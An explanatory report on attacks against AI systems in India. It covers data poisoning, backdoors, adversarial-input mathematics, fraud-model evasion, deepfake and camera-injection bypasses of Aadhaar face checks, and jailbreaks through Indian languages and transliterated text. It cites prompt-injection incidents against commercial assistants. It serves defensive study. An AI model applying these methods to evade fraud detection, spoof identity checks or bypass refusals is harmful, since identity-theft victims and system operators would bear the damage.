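# Security risks to AI systems in India: adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model theft

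## What attacks on AI systems are, and why India treats them as a national matter

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong answers, ignore its restrictions, stop working or reveal what it contains. The attacker may not need to steal a password or find a bug, because the weakness often lies in how the system learned its task from data. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. The first poisoning attacks in the field, in 2006 and 2008, targeted computer-worm detectors and spam filters. In India, the subject now appears in official speeches and training material, as banks, telecom operators and public services add AI to systems that much of the population depends on.

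### How a model learns, and where an attack can enter

A bank that wants software to spot fraudulent card payments collects past payments, labels each one genuine or fraudulent, and describes each by numbers, such as the amount, the hour and a code for the merchant's country. The model is a formula that turns those numbers into a score, and the formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are more or less random and the scores are useless. A training program compares each score with the true label, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds the weights hold whatever the model has learned. A simple fraud model may have a few dozen weights and a large language model has billions, but in both cases anyone who has the file containing them can run the model.

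When the bank puts the model to use, its engineers normally freeze the weights. The formula then scores each new payment, and the bank uses the score to allow or block it. A language model works in broadly the same way, using fixed weights to turn input text into output text.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Data poisoning happens during training. The attacker plants or alters some of the examples, for instance by getting stolen-card payments at one merchant labelled as genuine, and the model learns from the false examples as well as the correct ones. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. It usually requires more of the attacker, who has to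 gain access to the training data and later place the trigger in an input. An attacker who supplies the finished model can also tamper with its weights directly, which is a risk for anyone who downloads a model that someone else trained.

Attackers use adversarial inputs against a model that is already in use, changing what goes into the model but not the model itself. An attacker who knows the weights can use the same kind of calculation that trains the model, but hold the weights fixed and adjust the input in whatever direction lowers the fraud score. Attacks of this kind on language models include jailbreaks, which are prompts that make the model produce what its safety training should make it refuse, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads on a user's behalf.

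Attackers can also steal a finished model. In model extraction, they send it many queries and use the answers to reconstruct all or part of it. Vassilev and colleagues report that this method cannot produce an exact copy and that even an equivalent one generally requires a prohibitive amount of computation, yet researchers have extracted several kinds of model from online services. A cruder method is to break into a server and copy the weights file. This is an ordinary intrusion, and the taxonomy leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI to conventional cybersecurity. With either method, the owner loses an investment and the thief can use a working copy to prepare adversarial inputs at their own pace.

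### The threat model of a bank's fraud detector

Whether a system is vulnerable depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, what they know, and what they can access or change. An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, black-box if they know next to nothing and can only use the system as others do, and gray-box if their knowledge falls in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they are useful for testing a defence against the worst case.

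Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, worked out such a model for card fraud. The fraudster's goal is to have the bank's system accept his payments as genuine. He does not have to fool a human eye, as someone doctoring a photograph might, because investigators look only at the few payments that the system flags. As for knowledge, he may understand in general how banks build these systems, but he does not have the weights, and he does not know the purchase history of the card he has stolen or of the terminal where he uses it. His access is narrow too. The authors write a payment as three groups of features,

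x = (x_c, x_k, x_u),

where the fraudster controls x_c (the amount, say), knows x_k but cannot change it (the card's details), and cannot see x_u (the histories). The payment goes through only if both the bank's hand-written rules and its trained model accept it. And he gets no free practice: each attempt is a real payment, and a failed one may cost him the card.

The paper then tests an attack that respects these limits. A program proposes values for x_c, learns only whether the payment went through, and adjusts. On synthetic data with both histories hidden, it got 80% of its first 300 fraudulent payments past a neural network, and 97% over 4,000 attempts. Against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the figures were 24% and 28%. Before the attack, the two models had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud (81% and 82%), so a bank that tested them only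 on past cases would not have seen this difference. The percentages do not estimate what would happen at a real bank, because the experiment used simplified laboratory engines and equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent payments, and 4,000 attempts would require many stolen cards.

*Foe for Fraud* (2025) assumes a different attacker, one with full access to a fraud model. It used that model's internal calculations to craft altered payments, then tried the same payments on a second model of another type. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the second model, but both models were trained on the same dataset, and Lunghi and colleagues doubt that many fraudsters could obtain labelled data of that kind. An employee or contractor who handles the bank's fraud labels could poison the model without any stolen cards, so limits on card use would not stop them.

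### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Indian public debate often treats attacks on AI and attacks that use AI as the same thing. The first kind targets the model itself, while in the second a criminal uses the model as a tool and the target may be a person or an ordinary computer. At a panel during the AI summit in February 2026, the moderator Samrat Kishor made a related distinction about defence, between "AI for cybersecurity" and "cybersecurity for AI" (transcript in Digital Watch's *Scaling AI for Billions*, 2026). The discussion then alternated between the two, covering poisoned models as well as deepfakes and phishing.

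The remedies differ because different things have failed. If a cloned voice persuades an accountant to send money, the company needs a rule that staff call back on a known number. If software finds and exploits a hole in a server, the operator has to close the hole, and faster than before. On 25 May 2026, India's national agency for cyber incidents, CERT-In (2026), issued a blueprint on AI-assisted exploitation that addresses weaknesses of this second kind: exposed services, weak credentials, insecure interfaces and misconfigured systems. A bank could follow all of that advice and still have a fraud model that has learned from poisoned labels. Its servers would be up to date and its login records clean, because the fault is in the model's weights. The bank would have to trace its training data, retrain the model, test it with hostile inputs, and limit what the system may do based on the model's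 output alone.

These remedies are also less certain than a software patch. Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proofs of security. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

Some cases fall under both headings because the attacker uses one AI system against another. Examples are the fraud program of Lunghi and colleagues and a deepfake generator used against a face-matching app. The choice of remedy depends on what failed, which in both cases was a model, and hardly at all on what the attacker used.

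### Why officials call the risk national

Several government bodies share responsibility. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes policy on digital technology and AI. CERT-In, which is part of MeitY, responds to cyber incidents under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, and writes guidelines for security audits. The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) has protected the computer systems of critical sectors since 2014 as a unit of the National Technical Research Organisation, a technical intelligence agency. The National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS) supports the council that advises the prime minister on security, and it organised the 2024 national cybersecurity exercise, according to the Press Information Bureau. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which MeitY announced in January 2025, works with universities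 and research institutions on AI testing and safety.

The argument these bodies make most often starts from how much of Indian life depends on a few digital systems, such as Aadhaar, the biometric identity number; the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts; and FASTag, which collects road tolls. The Press Information Bureau counted over 21 billion UPI transactions in December 2025, worth more than ₹27 lakh crore (27 trillion rupees). In May 2026 the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Navin Kumar Singh, said that the growth of such systems had given criminals and state-backed hackers more opportunities to attack, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *India needs AI to fight AI as cyber threats grow* (2026). He extended the point to power, ports, railways, telecom and aviation in the same speech, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *CyberComm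 2026* (2026).

This argument is incomplete for AI. The volume of payments shows how much a failure could cost, but not whether payments depend on an AI model or whether many banks use the same one. Concentration makes an attack on AI a national matter only if a shared system relies on a model's decision, or if many institutions buy their model from one supplier. Carnegie India's *Cyber Securing AI Infrastructure* (2025) records a more relevant question from a July 2025 roundtable, where participants asked whether India's public digital systems have built-in safeguards for the AI now being added to them or depend on ad hoc fixes, but it gives no answer. Singh's remedy, "AI to fight AI", may help defenders detect intrusions sooner, but it does not fix a model that has already learned from poisoned data, and it gives defenders another model to protect.

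The law takes a similar view of what is critical. In a 2024 reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, the junior minister Jitin Prasada gave the statutory definition of critical information infrastructure as a computer resource whose incapacitation or destruction would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, public health or safety. This definition is based on the harm that would follow if the resource stopped working, but a deceived fraud model keeps running and can do damage while every indicator shows normal service. The NCIIPC describes its task more broadly, including unauthorised modification and use, which plainly covers tampering with training data. It is arguable whether that description also covers a crafted payment that arrives by the same route as every customer's.

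India also treats these attacks as a national matter because it depends on foreign technology. At the Carnegie India roundtable, some participants worried about American and Chinese datasets in Indian models, especially in health care. GovInsider's *To beat AI-powered attacks, India's Ministry of Defence is fighting fire* links cyber resilience to who owns, trains and governs the AI. In September 2026, Prasanth Balakrishnan, one of the astronauts of India's Gaganyaan programme, went further and made the argument in the headline of Onmanorama's *No amount of cybersecurity is enough unless India develops its own AI* (2026). Indian models would let the country's institutions inspect the training data and would remove the risk that a foreign supplier withdraws its service. But training a model in India would not make it harder to deceive. A developer in Bengaluru who collects text from the open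 internet also collects whatever an attacker has planted there.

Hostile states are another concern. G. Narendra Nath, joint secretary at the NSCS, said at the February 2026 panel that adversarial states and large hostile enterprises have strong motives to think hard about using AI as a weapon, while the firms adopting it are thinking about productivity. The roundtable's participants pointed to Chinese investment in AI-driven cyber capabilities. Both remarks concern attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI systems, and neither Nath nor the participants gave an example of a state that had poisoned or deceived an Indian model.

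### What the officials say is different about AI

Nath has given the most technical official description of the problem, twice within a few days. The Tribune's *CII collaborates with MeitY for conference on democratizing AI for economic growth* (2026), a news-agency report of 18 February 2026, summarises his speech to an industry conference without giving the date of the speech. The transcript of his panel with Kishor on 20 February records his own words.

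Nath's central point was that in AI, "the data itself is the control". Engineers of older systems keep the commands that run a system (the control plane) apart from the traffic that passes through it, and can restrict who touches the commands. His point holds for language models. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model together, and they compare this to the decades-old flaw that lets an attacker type database commands into a web form. Nath also said that inputs poison a model, which then drifts over time. That happens only if the operator feeds those inputs back into training. If the weights stay frozen, a hostile input can spoil one answer or one session but doesn't change the model.

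According to The Tribune, he also raised the provenance of data (where it came from and who has handled it) and the risks of using outside AI vendors. The two issues are linked, because a bank that buys its fraud-detection model may have no record of the data used to train it. He advised companies to write security, auditability and accountability into their contracts.

The hardest item on his list is telling a malfunction from an attack. Suppose the bank's detector begins to miss more fraud. Customers may have changed how they spend, a common problem that engineers call drift. The designers may have built the model badly. Or fraudsters may have found a pattern that gets through, or someone may have corrupted the training labels. From outside, all of these look like the same drop in performance, and only some of them are a matter for CERT-In. An agency that counts incidents will miss attacks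 that a bank has attributed to poor performance.

Nath told the panel that India did not yet have frameworks for assessing whether an AI system is secure and does what its seller claims. His office had been funding a project to write one since November 2024. He said that security was mature in finance but not in health care, though hospitals were just as keen to adopt AI. Daisy Chittilapilly of Cisco told the same panel that, in her company's survey of just under 1,000 large Indian enterprises, 90% wanted to deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) within the year, but about a third could understand and deal with threats to AI. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such a gap.

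Since November 2025, officials have had a government primer on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence Security*, which Singal wrote for the National e-Governance Division, the MeitY body that trains officials in digital government. The division calls it a case study, but it contains no Indian cases. It classifies attacks by stage of development, much as the American taxonomy does, and illustrates them with invented examples, such as a face-recognition system that admits anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. Under its disclaimer, the text is for "educational and illustrative purposes only" and is not official policy.

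Singal lists ten real incidents, all of them foreign. Only three are attacks on AI in the sense used here: a malicious prompt that a hacker inserted into Amazon's coding assistant, an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, and a demonstration that planted false memories in Google's Gemini. The others include a hiring chatbot whose administrators had left the password as "123456", a lawyer who filed citations that ChatGPT had made up, a deepfake of the US secretary of state, and a theft of insurance customers' records that, by Singal's description, did not involve AI.

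## Inputs altered to deceive cameras, face matching and fraud detection

The calculation used to create an adversarial input can change a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Outsiders who never see the model's weights use variations of this calculation.

### Calculating the change

Let x be the input, a list of n numbers such as the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y be its correct label. The loss, L(x, y), measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for a change d that makes the loss as large as possible while no single number moves by more than a small limit e:

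maximise L(x + d, y), with |d_i| ≤ e for every i.

Over small distances the loss is close to a straight line in each direction. If g_i is its slope with respect to input number i, then

L(x + d, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1 d_1 + g_2 d_2 + … + g_n d_n.

Each term is largest when d_i has the full size e and the same sign as g_i. This gives the one-step attack that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method:

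x' = x + e · sign(g).

A single backward pass through the network gives all the slopes at once, so the attack costs about as much as one training step on one picture. But a deep network is only roughly straight over the distance e. Attackers therefore usually take many smaller steps of size a and recalculate the slopes after each:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + a · sign(g(x_t))).

The clip operation keeps each number within e of its original value and within the range from 0 to 1. This iterated version, projected gradient descent, is the usual starting point for testing a defence. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces y with that label and reverses the sign, so that each step lowers the loss.

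A linear model shows why small changes are enough. Suppose it scores a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels by multiplying each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight and adding up the results, and suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. He goes up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so every change adds to the score, and the total shift is

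10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If the model accepts any image that scores above zero, an image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and is accepted. Random noise of the same size would hardly change the score because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift from noise would be 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the attacker's, so a model that copes well with a noisy camera may still do badly against an attacker. The attacker's shift is smaller when there are fewer inputs. With 100 pixels and the same weights, it would be at most 0.01.

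Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that this near-linearity explained the weakness of deep networks. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that networks learn these patterns although people cannot see them. To test this, the researchers altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. The new network still recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a model that learns to ignore the faint patterns must lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

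### Attacking without the weights, and in front of a real camera

An outsider can train a substitute model, use it to calculate an altered input, and send that input to the real model. The input often deceives both because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns. In a 2016 experiment, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used a substitute model to alter handwritten digits, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misread 96% and 89% of them, respectively. Digits are an easy case, and a face matcher trained on private data should be harder to imitate.

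The other route is to query the real model repeatedly. If it returns a numerical score, the attacker can change the input slightly and estimate the slopes from how the score changes. Changing 10,000 pixels one at a time would take at least 10,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks change many pixels together in random patterns. If the model returns only yes or no, the attacker can start from an input that it accepts and move it gradually towards the one he wants, keeping only the changes that still get a yes. The fraud program of Lunghi and colleagues also learned from accept-or-refuse answers. An operator can make these attacks harder by returning as little information as possible and limiting the number of attempts.

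In front of a real camera the attacker does not control the pixels. A pattern calculated for one photograph usually fails once someone prints it, because angle, distance and lighting all alter what the camera records. The remedy is to simulate many such conditions and look for one pattern that works on average:

maximise the average of L(t(x + d), y) over many simulated conditions t.

Attacks on physical objects usually limit the area of the pattern instead of the change e to each pixel. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker wants, but it must fit on something like a sticker or a pair of spectacles. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition model identify the wearer as someone else. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their target model misread the sign in every laboratory image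 and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Both teams knew the weights of the models they attacked.

Make-up can also defeat face recognition. In a 2021 experiment by Nitzan Guetta and colleagues, a face-recognition system identified people in 47.57% of video frames when they wore no make-up and in 1.22% when they wore make-up designed by a program. This attack hides a person from a camera that searches a crowd, but it is of little use against an identity check, where a thief has to look like a particular victim to get in.

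### How an Aadhaar face check works

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs Aadhaar and lets banks, government departments and other approved bodies check a person's face against the record for the Aadhaar number that he or she gives. The IT ministry's Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in March 2026 that the service uses AI and machine learning, according to the Press Information Bureau (PIB) in *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). He did not describe the design, but modern face matchers generally work alike. Software finds the face in the picture, crops and straightens it, and passes it to a neural network, F, which turns it into a list of a few hundred numbers. Training has pushed the lists for two pictures of the same person close together and the lists for different people apart. The system accepts the match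 if

s(F(x), F(v)) ≥ T,

where x is the new picture, v the picture on record, s a measure of similarity and T a threshold. A higher T turns away more impostors and also more genuine people who have aged or are standing in poor light. An attacker replaces the loss with the similarity and looks for a small d that raises s(F(x + d), F(v)) above T.

Face matching alone would accept a good photograph of the right person, so a liveness check estimates whether a living face is in front of the camera. In an active check, the person has to blink or turn their head. A passive check analyses the image for signs of a copy, such as the flatness of paper, the pixel grid of a screen or odd reflections. According to a reply in the Parliament of India on the use of Aadhaar in national examinations, face authentication has liveness detection.

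Use of face authentication has grown quickly. UIDAI (2025) recorded over 1.3 billion face authentications from the service's introduction in October 2022 to March 2025, about 1.02 billion of them in the last twelve months. In November 2025 there were 282.9 million, up from 120.4 million a year earlier (PIB, 2025, *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November*). That was about one in eight of all Aadhaar authentications that month, and the rest used fingerprints, iris scans, one-time passwords or personal details. The November figure may be higher than average because many pensioners renew their proof-of-life certificates that month, and nearly 60% of those who did so digitally used their faces. The total for all methods has since risen. In September 2026, UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, put it at about 100 million a day and said the authority was preparing for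 250 to 300 million (Panda, 2026, *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day*).

### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes that replace its signal

In a presentation attack, the camera works properly and films a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask, or a deepfake playing on another phone. The fake has to look convincing when filmed and pass the liveness check. In a camera injection attack, the attacker feeds the app a false video stream in place of the camera's. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, lists virtual cameras, emulated devices, and tampering with the browser or with data on the network as ways of doing this. It also says that injection has become the main way of getting deepfakes into biometric systems, though it has a commercial interest in that claim. Injection does have a technical advantage, because an injected video has no paper edges or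 screen glare for a passive liveness check to find.

A deepfake passes the matcher because it looks like the victim, and a human clerk might accept it too. With an adversarial perturbation, the calculated change d, the clerk would still see the attacker's own face, but F would turn it into numbers close to the victim's. A more accurate matcher may do little against a deepfake and may not stop a perturbation either.

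Attackers can also combine these methods. A faint perturbation needs exact pixel values, which injection supplies but a printed photograph does not. Requiring proof that the video came from a real camera would therefore stop both injected deepfakes and injected perturbations, but not a mask or patterned spectacles, since those are worn in front of a real camera.

UIDAI's limits on the service make some of these attacks harder. PIB's summary of the March 2026 reply lists certified devices, a limited authentication response, and logs that user organisations keep for two years. The limited response gives a query attack little information, and thousands of attempts against one Aadhaar number would leave a record in the logs. Encryption protects the picture on its way to UIDAI but does not help if a false picture entered the app before encryption.

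### Reported bypasses and UIDAI's countermeasures

The most detailed allegation of a bypass comes from Ahmedabad, where the police arrested four men in April 2026. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026), the police say the accused used a photograph of a local businessman to make a deepfake video with simulated blinking and facial movement, which passed the Aadhaar face check. They then allegedly replaced the mobile number on his record, opened his DigiLocker (the government's online document store) and applied for loans in his name. Three of the four ran or worked with Common Service Centres, the kiosks where people use government services, and the police say the group used an Aadhaar update kit from one of them.

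If the account is right, the video passed a liveness check that relies on blinking. It is unclear from the account whether the men played the video to the kit's camera or bypassed the camera and fed it in directly, and these two weaknesses need different fixes. The alleged fraud also depended on people with access to official equipment, and certifying a device gives little protection when its operator is involved in the crime.

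In June 2026 the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre warned banks about the same technique. It said fraudsters draw people into video calls, record them blinking, speaking and turning their heads, and use the recordings to build a replica that may pass liveness checks and video identity checks, according to ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026). The fraudster has therefore already recorded the movements an active check asks for. The centre issued the warning as general guidance, and Mint's *Govt flags AI-driven identity fraud risks in banking, fintech sector* reports that the centre said the advisory does not indicate a vulnerability in any specific organisation or platform. The advisory is evidence that the method exists, but not of how often it works on Aadhaar.

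Fraudsters had earlier taken thumbprints and Aadhaar numbers from land-registration records in Karnataka, made three-dimensional copies of the prints and withdrawn money where the payment system had no liveness check, according to Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks*. UIDAI had promised to roll out such a check in March 2023. Faces and fingerprints are not secret, and victims cannot change them after a theft, so the system's security depends heavily on liveness checks.

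UIDAI has since sought outside help to detect deepfakes, masks and other spoofs. A notice on the government's Digital India site invited applications until 15 November 2025 for methods that work in real time or close to it, "across demographics, devices, and environments". Covering that range is the hardest part, because a detector trained mainly on images from good phones in good light may reject an elderly villager with a cheap phone. The operator may then have to make the check less strict for everyone. UIDAI had also announced a bug bounty in 2022 for 20 selected hackers to look for flaws in its central database. Such bounties are good at finding software bugs, but a fake face that the model accepts counts as a bug only if the programme's rules include it.

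In September 2026 the authority released a software kit that lets banks and other firms build the face check into their own apps, with AI-based liveness and anti-spoofing checks, according to The Indian Express' *UIDAI rolls out face authentication software to ease digital onboarding* (2026). Until then users also needed a separate UIDAI app, FaceRD. The kit comes with a test environment where firms can simulate spoofing attempts before they go live. In Panda's report, Mishra called the contest over liveness "a cat-and-mouse game". He also described an arrangement in which authentication runs on a bank's own server, so that a breach there does not spread to UIDAI. The strength of the check then depends partly on how well each bank secures its own systems. If the liveness model runs on the phone, an attacker can also reverse-engineer the app and practise spoofing it offline, where no server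 logs the failed attempts.

Aadhaar holders can also lock their biometrics so that no one can use them until the holder unlocks them. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar offline verification expands as biometric security use grows* (2026) reports 46 million lock and unlock transactions through the Aadhaar app. If each came from a different person, they would cover about 3% of the 1.34 billion holders, but the true share must be lower because a person who locks and then unlocks is counted twice.

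### What a miss rate means at this volume

Take UIDAI's 282.9 million face authentications in November 2025 and suppose, purely for illustration, that one attempt in 100,000 was an attack and that the detector missed 5% of attacks. Then

282.9 million × 1/100,000 × 0.05 ≈ 141

false faces would have passed that month, out of about 2,830 attempts. With one attack in 10,000, the number would be about 1,415. UIDAI's count is the only measured number here. The calculation shows that a detector which sounds good can still let through a steady supply of stolen identities, and it says nothing about how many people actually lost theirs.

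The detector would make far more mistakes by refusing genuine people. If it refused 1% of them, it would turn away 2.8 million in the month, roughly a thousand for every attack it caught under the first assumption. Some would be pensioners or people collecting benefits. An operator who sees millions of complaints and a few thousand attacks has a strong reason to relax the threshold.

An average miss rate can also mislead because attackers choose what to send. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 tries would give a 64% chance of at least one success. In practice the tries are not independent, and the misses are likely to cluster. One kind of fake may be caught every time while another gets through nearly every time, and criminals who find the second will use it on other victims. A useful test therefore reports the miss rate for each type of attack and shows the worst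 figure as prominently as the average.

### Payment fraud and images from drones

The same calculation works against payment-fraud models, but the limits on d are different. The changes can be large, as long as a fraudster can actually make them. He can lower the amount, choose the hour or pick another merchant, but he cannot move a merchant code by 0.01. The bank computes many other features from its own records, and some of these change with his behaviour. If he splits a payment of ₹40,000 into ten of ₹4,000, each amount looks more ordinary, but the count of payments in the past hour jumps. Designers can make evasion harder by relying more on features of this kind.

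None of this helps when a fraudster talks the victim into making the payment. The phone, location and password are all genuine, so the model has to assess the account that receives the money. The number of payments also limits how strict a bank's screening can be. UPI handled 25.47 billion payments in October 2026, according to Mint's *UPI average daily transaction value crosses ₹1 lakh crore for first time* (2026). A screen that wrongly stopped one payment in a thousand would have held up about 25 million.

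A painted or printed pattern could make a drone's image-recognition model overlook a vehicle or mistake it for something else. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues tested printed patches on and around real cars, and the patches substantially reduced how well a detector found the cars from above. The attack is harder against a drone flying higher, because the patch takes up fewer pixels in the image. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a patch one metre square fills only 100 pixels, and weather and shadow alter those. The attacker also has to guess which model the drone carries. Thermal cameras and radar usually don't register a printed colour pattern, so a drone that compares several sensors is harder to fool this way, though an ordinary decoy with a warm engine may still fool it.

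### How well the defences hold

The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training process:

choose the weights to minimise the average of [ the largest L(x + d, y) with |d_i| ≤ e ].

For every batch of examples, the program first runs an iterated attack on the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered examples right. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly ten times as much computation. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out that the model may also learn to resist only the kind of attack it trained on, so researchers now test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

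*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones to measure the drawbacks of this protection. The table gives averages for three datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Limit e | Correct, no attack | Correct under AutoAttack | Accuracy lost against the same or a similar network without the defence |
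|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model did much better than the average, classifying 93.6% of normal pictures correctly and 75.28% when an attacker could change each pixel value by about 3%. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of normal pictures right, so the robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture, so the last column of the table is the fairer comparison, although Bunzel had to use a related network as the reference for many CIFAR models. The comparison is recent, but the CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024.

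Newer methods bring modest gains. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network reached 84.50% accuracy on normal pictures and 55.79% under AutoAttack. Compared with an earlier method, its accuracy was about half a point higher under AutoAttack and no worse on normal pictures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to a smaller, adversarially trained network, which raises its accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss on normal pictures. Bigger models and more data also help, but earlier work summarised in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures fool people as well.

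These figures apply only to changes within e. The same survey of earlier work describes an attack that shifts a picture's colours but keeps its brightness, which cut the accuracy of image networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Patterned spectacles also exceed the limit, because they change a few pixels by far more than 8/255. Adversarial training offers no obvious protection against a good deepfake either, because the fake does resemble the victim and the matcher is correct to find them similar. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not translate directly into accuracy on faces, but at November 2025 volumes, each additional percentage point of wrongful refusals would affect 2.8 million authentications a month.

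Certified smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked it out in its usual form in 2019. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. If the top answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer at most p_B, no change smaller than

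R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The change in the 10,000-pixel example has size √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so this guarantee would not cover it.

On ImageNet, Cohen and his colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of pictures against any change within a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, a change of that size alters each colour value by about a third of one brightness step. At the same noise setting, accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67%, against roughly 76% for an ordinary network of the same type. Certifying each picture took 100,000 noisy copies, and the computing required would alone be a serious obstacle for a service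 with millions of users a day.

Input checks try to clean up an altered picture, for instance by blurring or compressing it, or to detect and refuse it. Their record against an attacker who knows about them is poor. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten detection methods in 2017. A year later Anish Athalye and the same two researchers completely broke six of nine newly published defences, and partly broke a seventh. The attacker adds the check to his calculation and maximises

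L(x + d, y) − c · D(x + d),

where D is the detector's suspicion score and c sets how much weight to give it. He then finds changes that deceive the model and look innocent to the detector. A check that has only ever faced old attacks has therefore not had much of a test.

Signals from outside the picture are more promising, because changing pixels does not affect them. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell real cameras from virtual ones using data on how the camera behaves during a session, and report in *Virtual camera detection* that it identifies injection attempts effectively. An attacker then has to imitate a phone's camera as well as a face. If the liveness check and the camera check each missed 5% of attacks, and their failures were independent, 0.25% of attacks would get past both. But a criminal with full control of the phone may be able to defeat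 both checks with the same tool, which would move the figure back towards 5%.

According to the police, the target in the Ahmedabad case was one of the independent signals, the registered mobile number. Indian services often send a one-time password to that number as a second check, so anyone who can change the number after passing a face check needs to beat only the face check. Many people want this convenience, and Biometric Update reports that more than 8.6 million have updated their numbers through the Aadhaar app. Sending a message to the old number and waiting before the new one takes effect would delay honest users, but it would give a victim who still has the old number a chance to object.

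## Attacks on language models through Indian languages and hidden instructions

An attacker can manipulate a language model with ordinary sentences, without calculating tiny changes to pixels. In a jailbreak, the user types these sentences, and the model sometimes answers a request in Tamil or in mixed Hindi and English that it would refuse in English. Prompt injection places the attacker's instructions in a document that the model reads, so the user may be unaware of the attack.

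### Why refusals learned in English may not carry over

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, and the model picks up dangerous information along with everything else. Refusal training comes later. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

−log P(refusal | request),

which makes the refusals more probable. No collection covers every harmful request, so the method relies on the model treating new requests like the ones in the collection. It will refuse a request in Kannada if the numbers that the network computes from the Kannada text resemble those it computes from the English examples.

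Developers have much less training text in Indian languages than in English. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, note that English often makes up more than 90% of the data in both stages of training. The tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces called tokens before the model reads it, adds to the problem. It uses a fixed list of tokens that favours strings common in the training data. A frequent English word is usually one token, while its Kannada equivalent may take several. The model then has to assemble the meaning from fragments that also occur in harmless words, and the signal that leads to a refusal in English may be weaker in Kannada.

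Many Indians also type Hindi or Tamil in the Latin alphabet, where spelling varies from person to person, and switch to English mid-sentence. Training data from the internet contains plenty of this. According to *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025), safety training examples mostly use standard spelling, so a model may understand a misspelled request without having learned to refuse it.

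### Mixed Hindi and English, with the sensitive words misspelled

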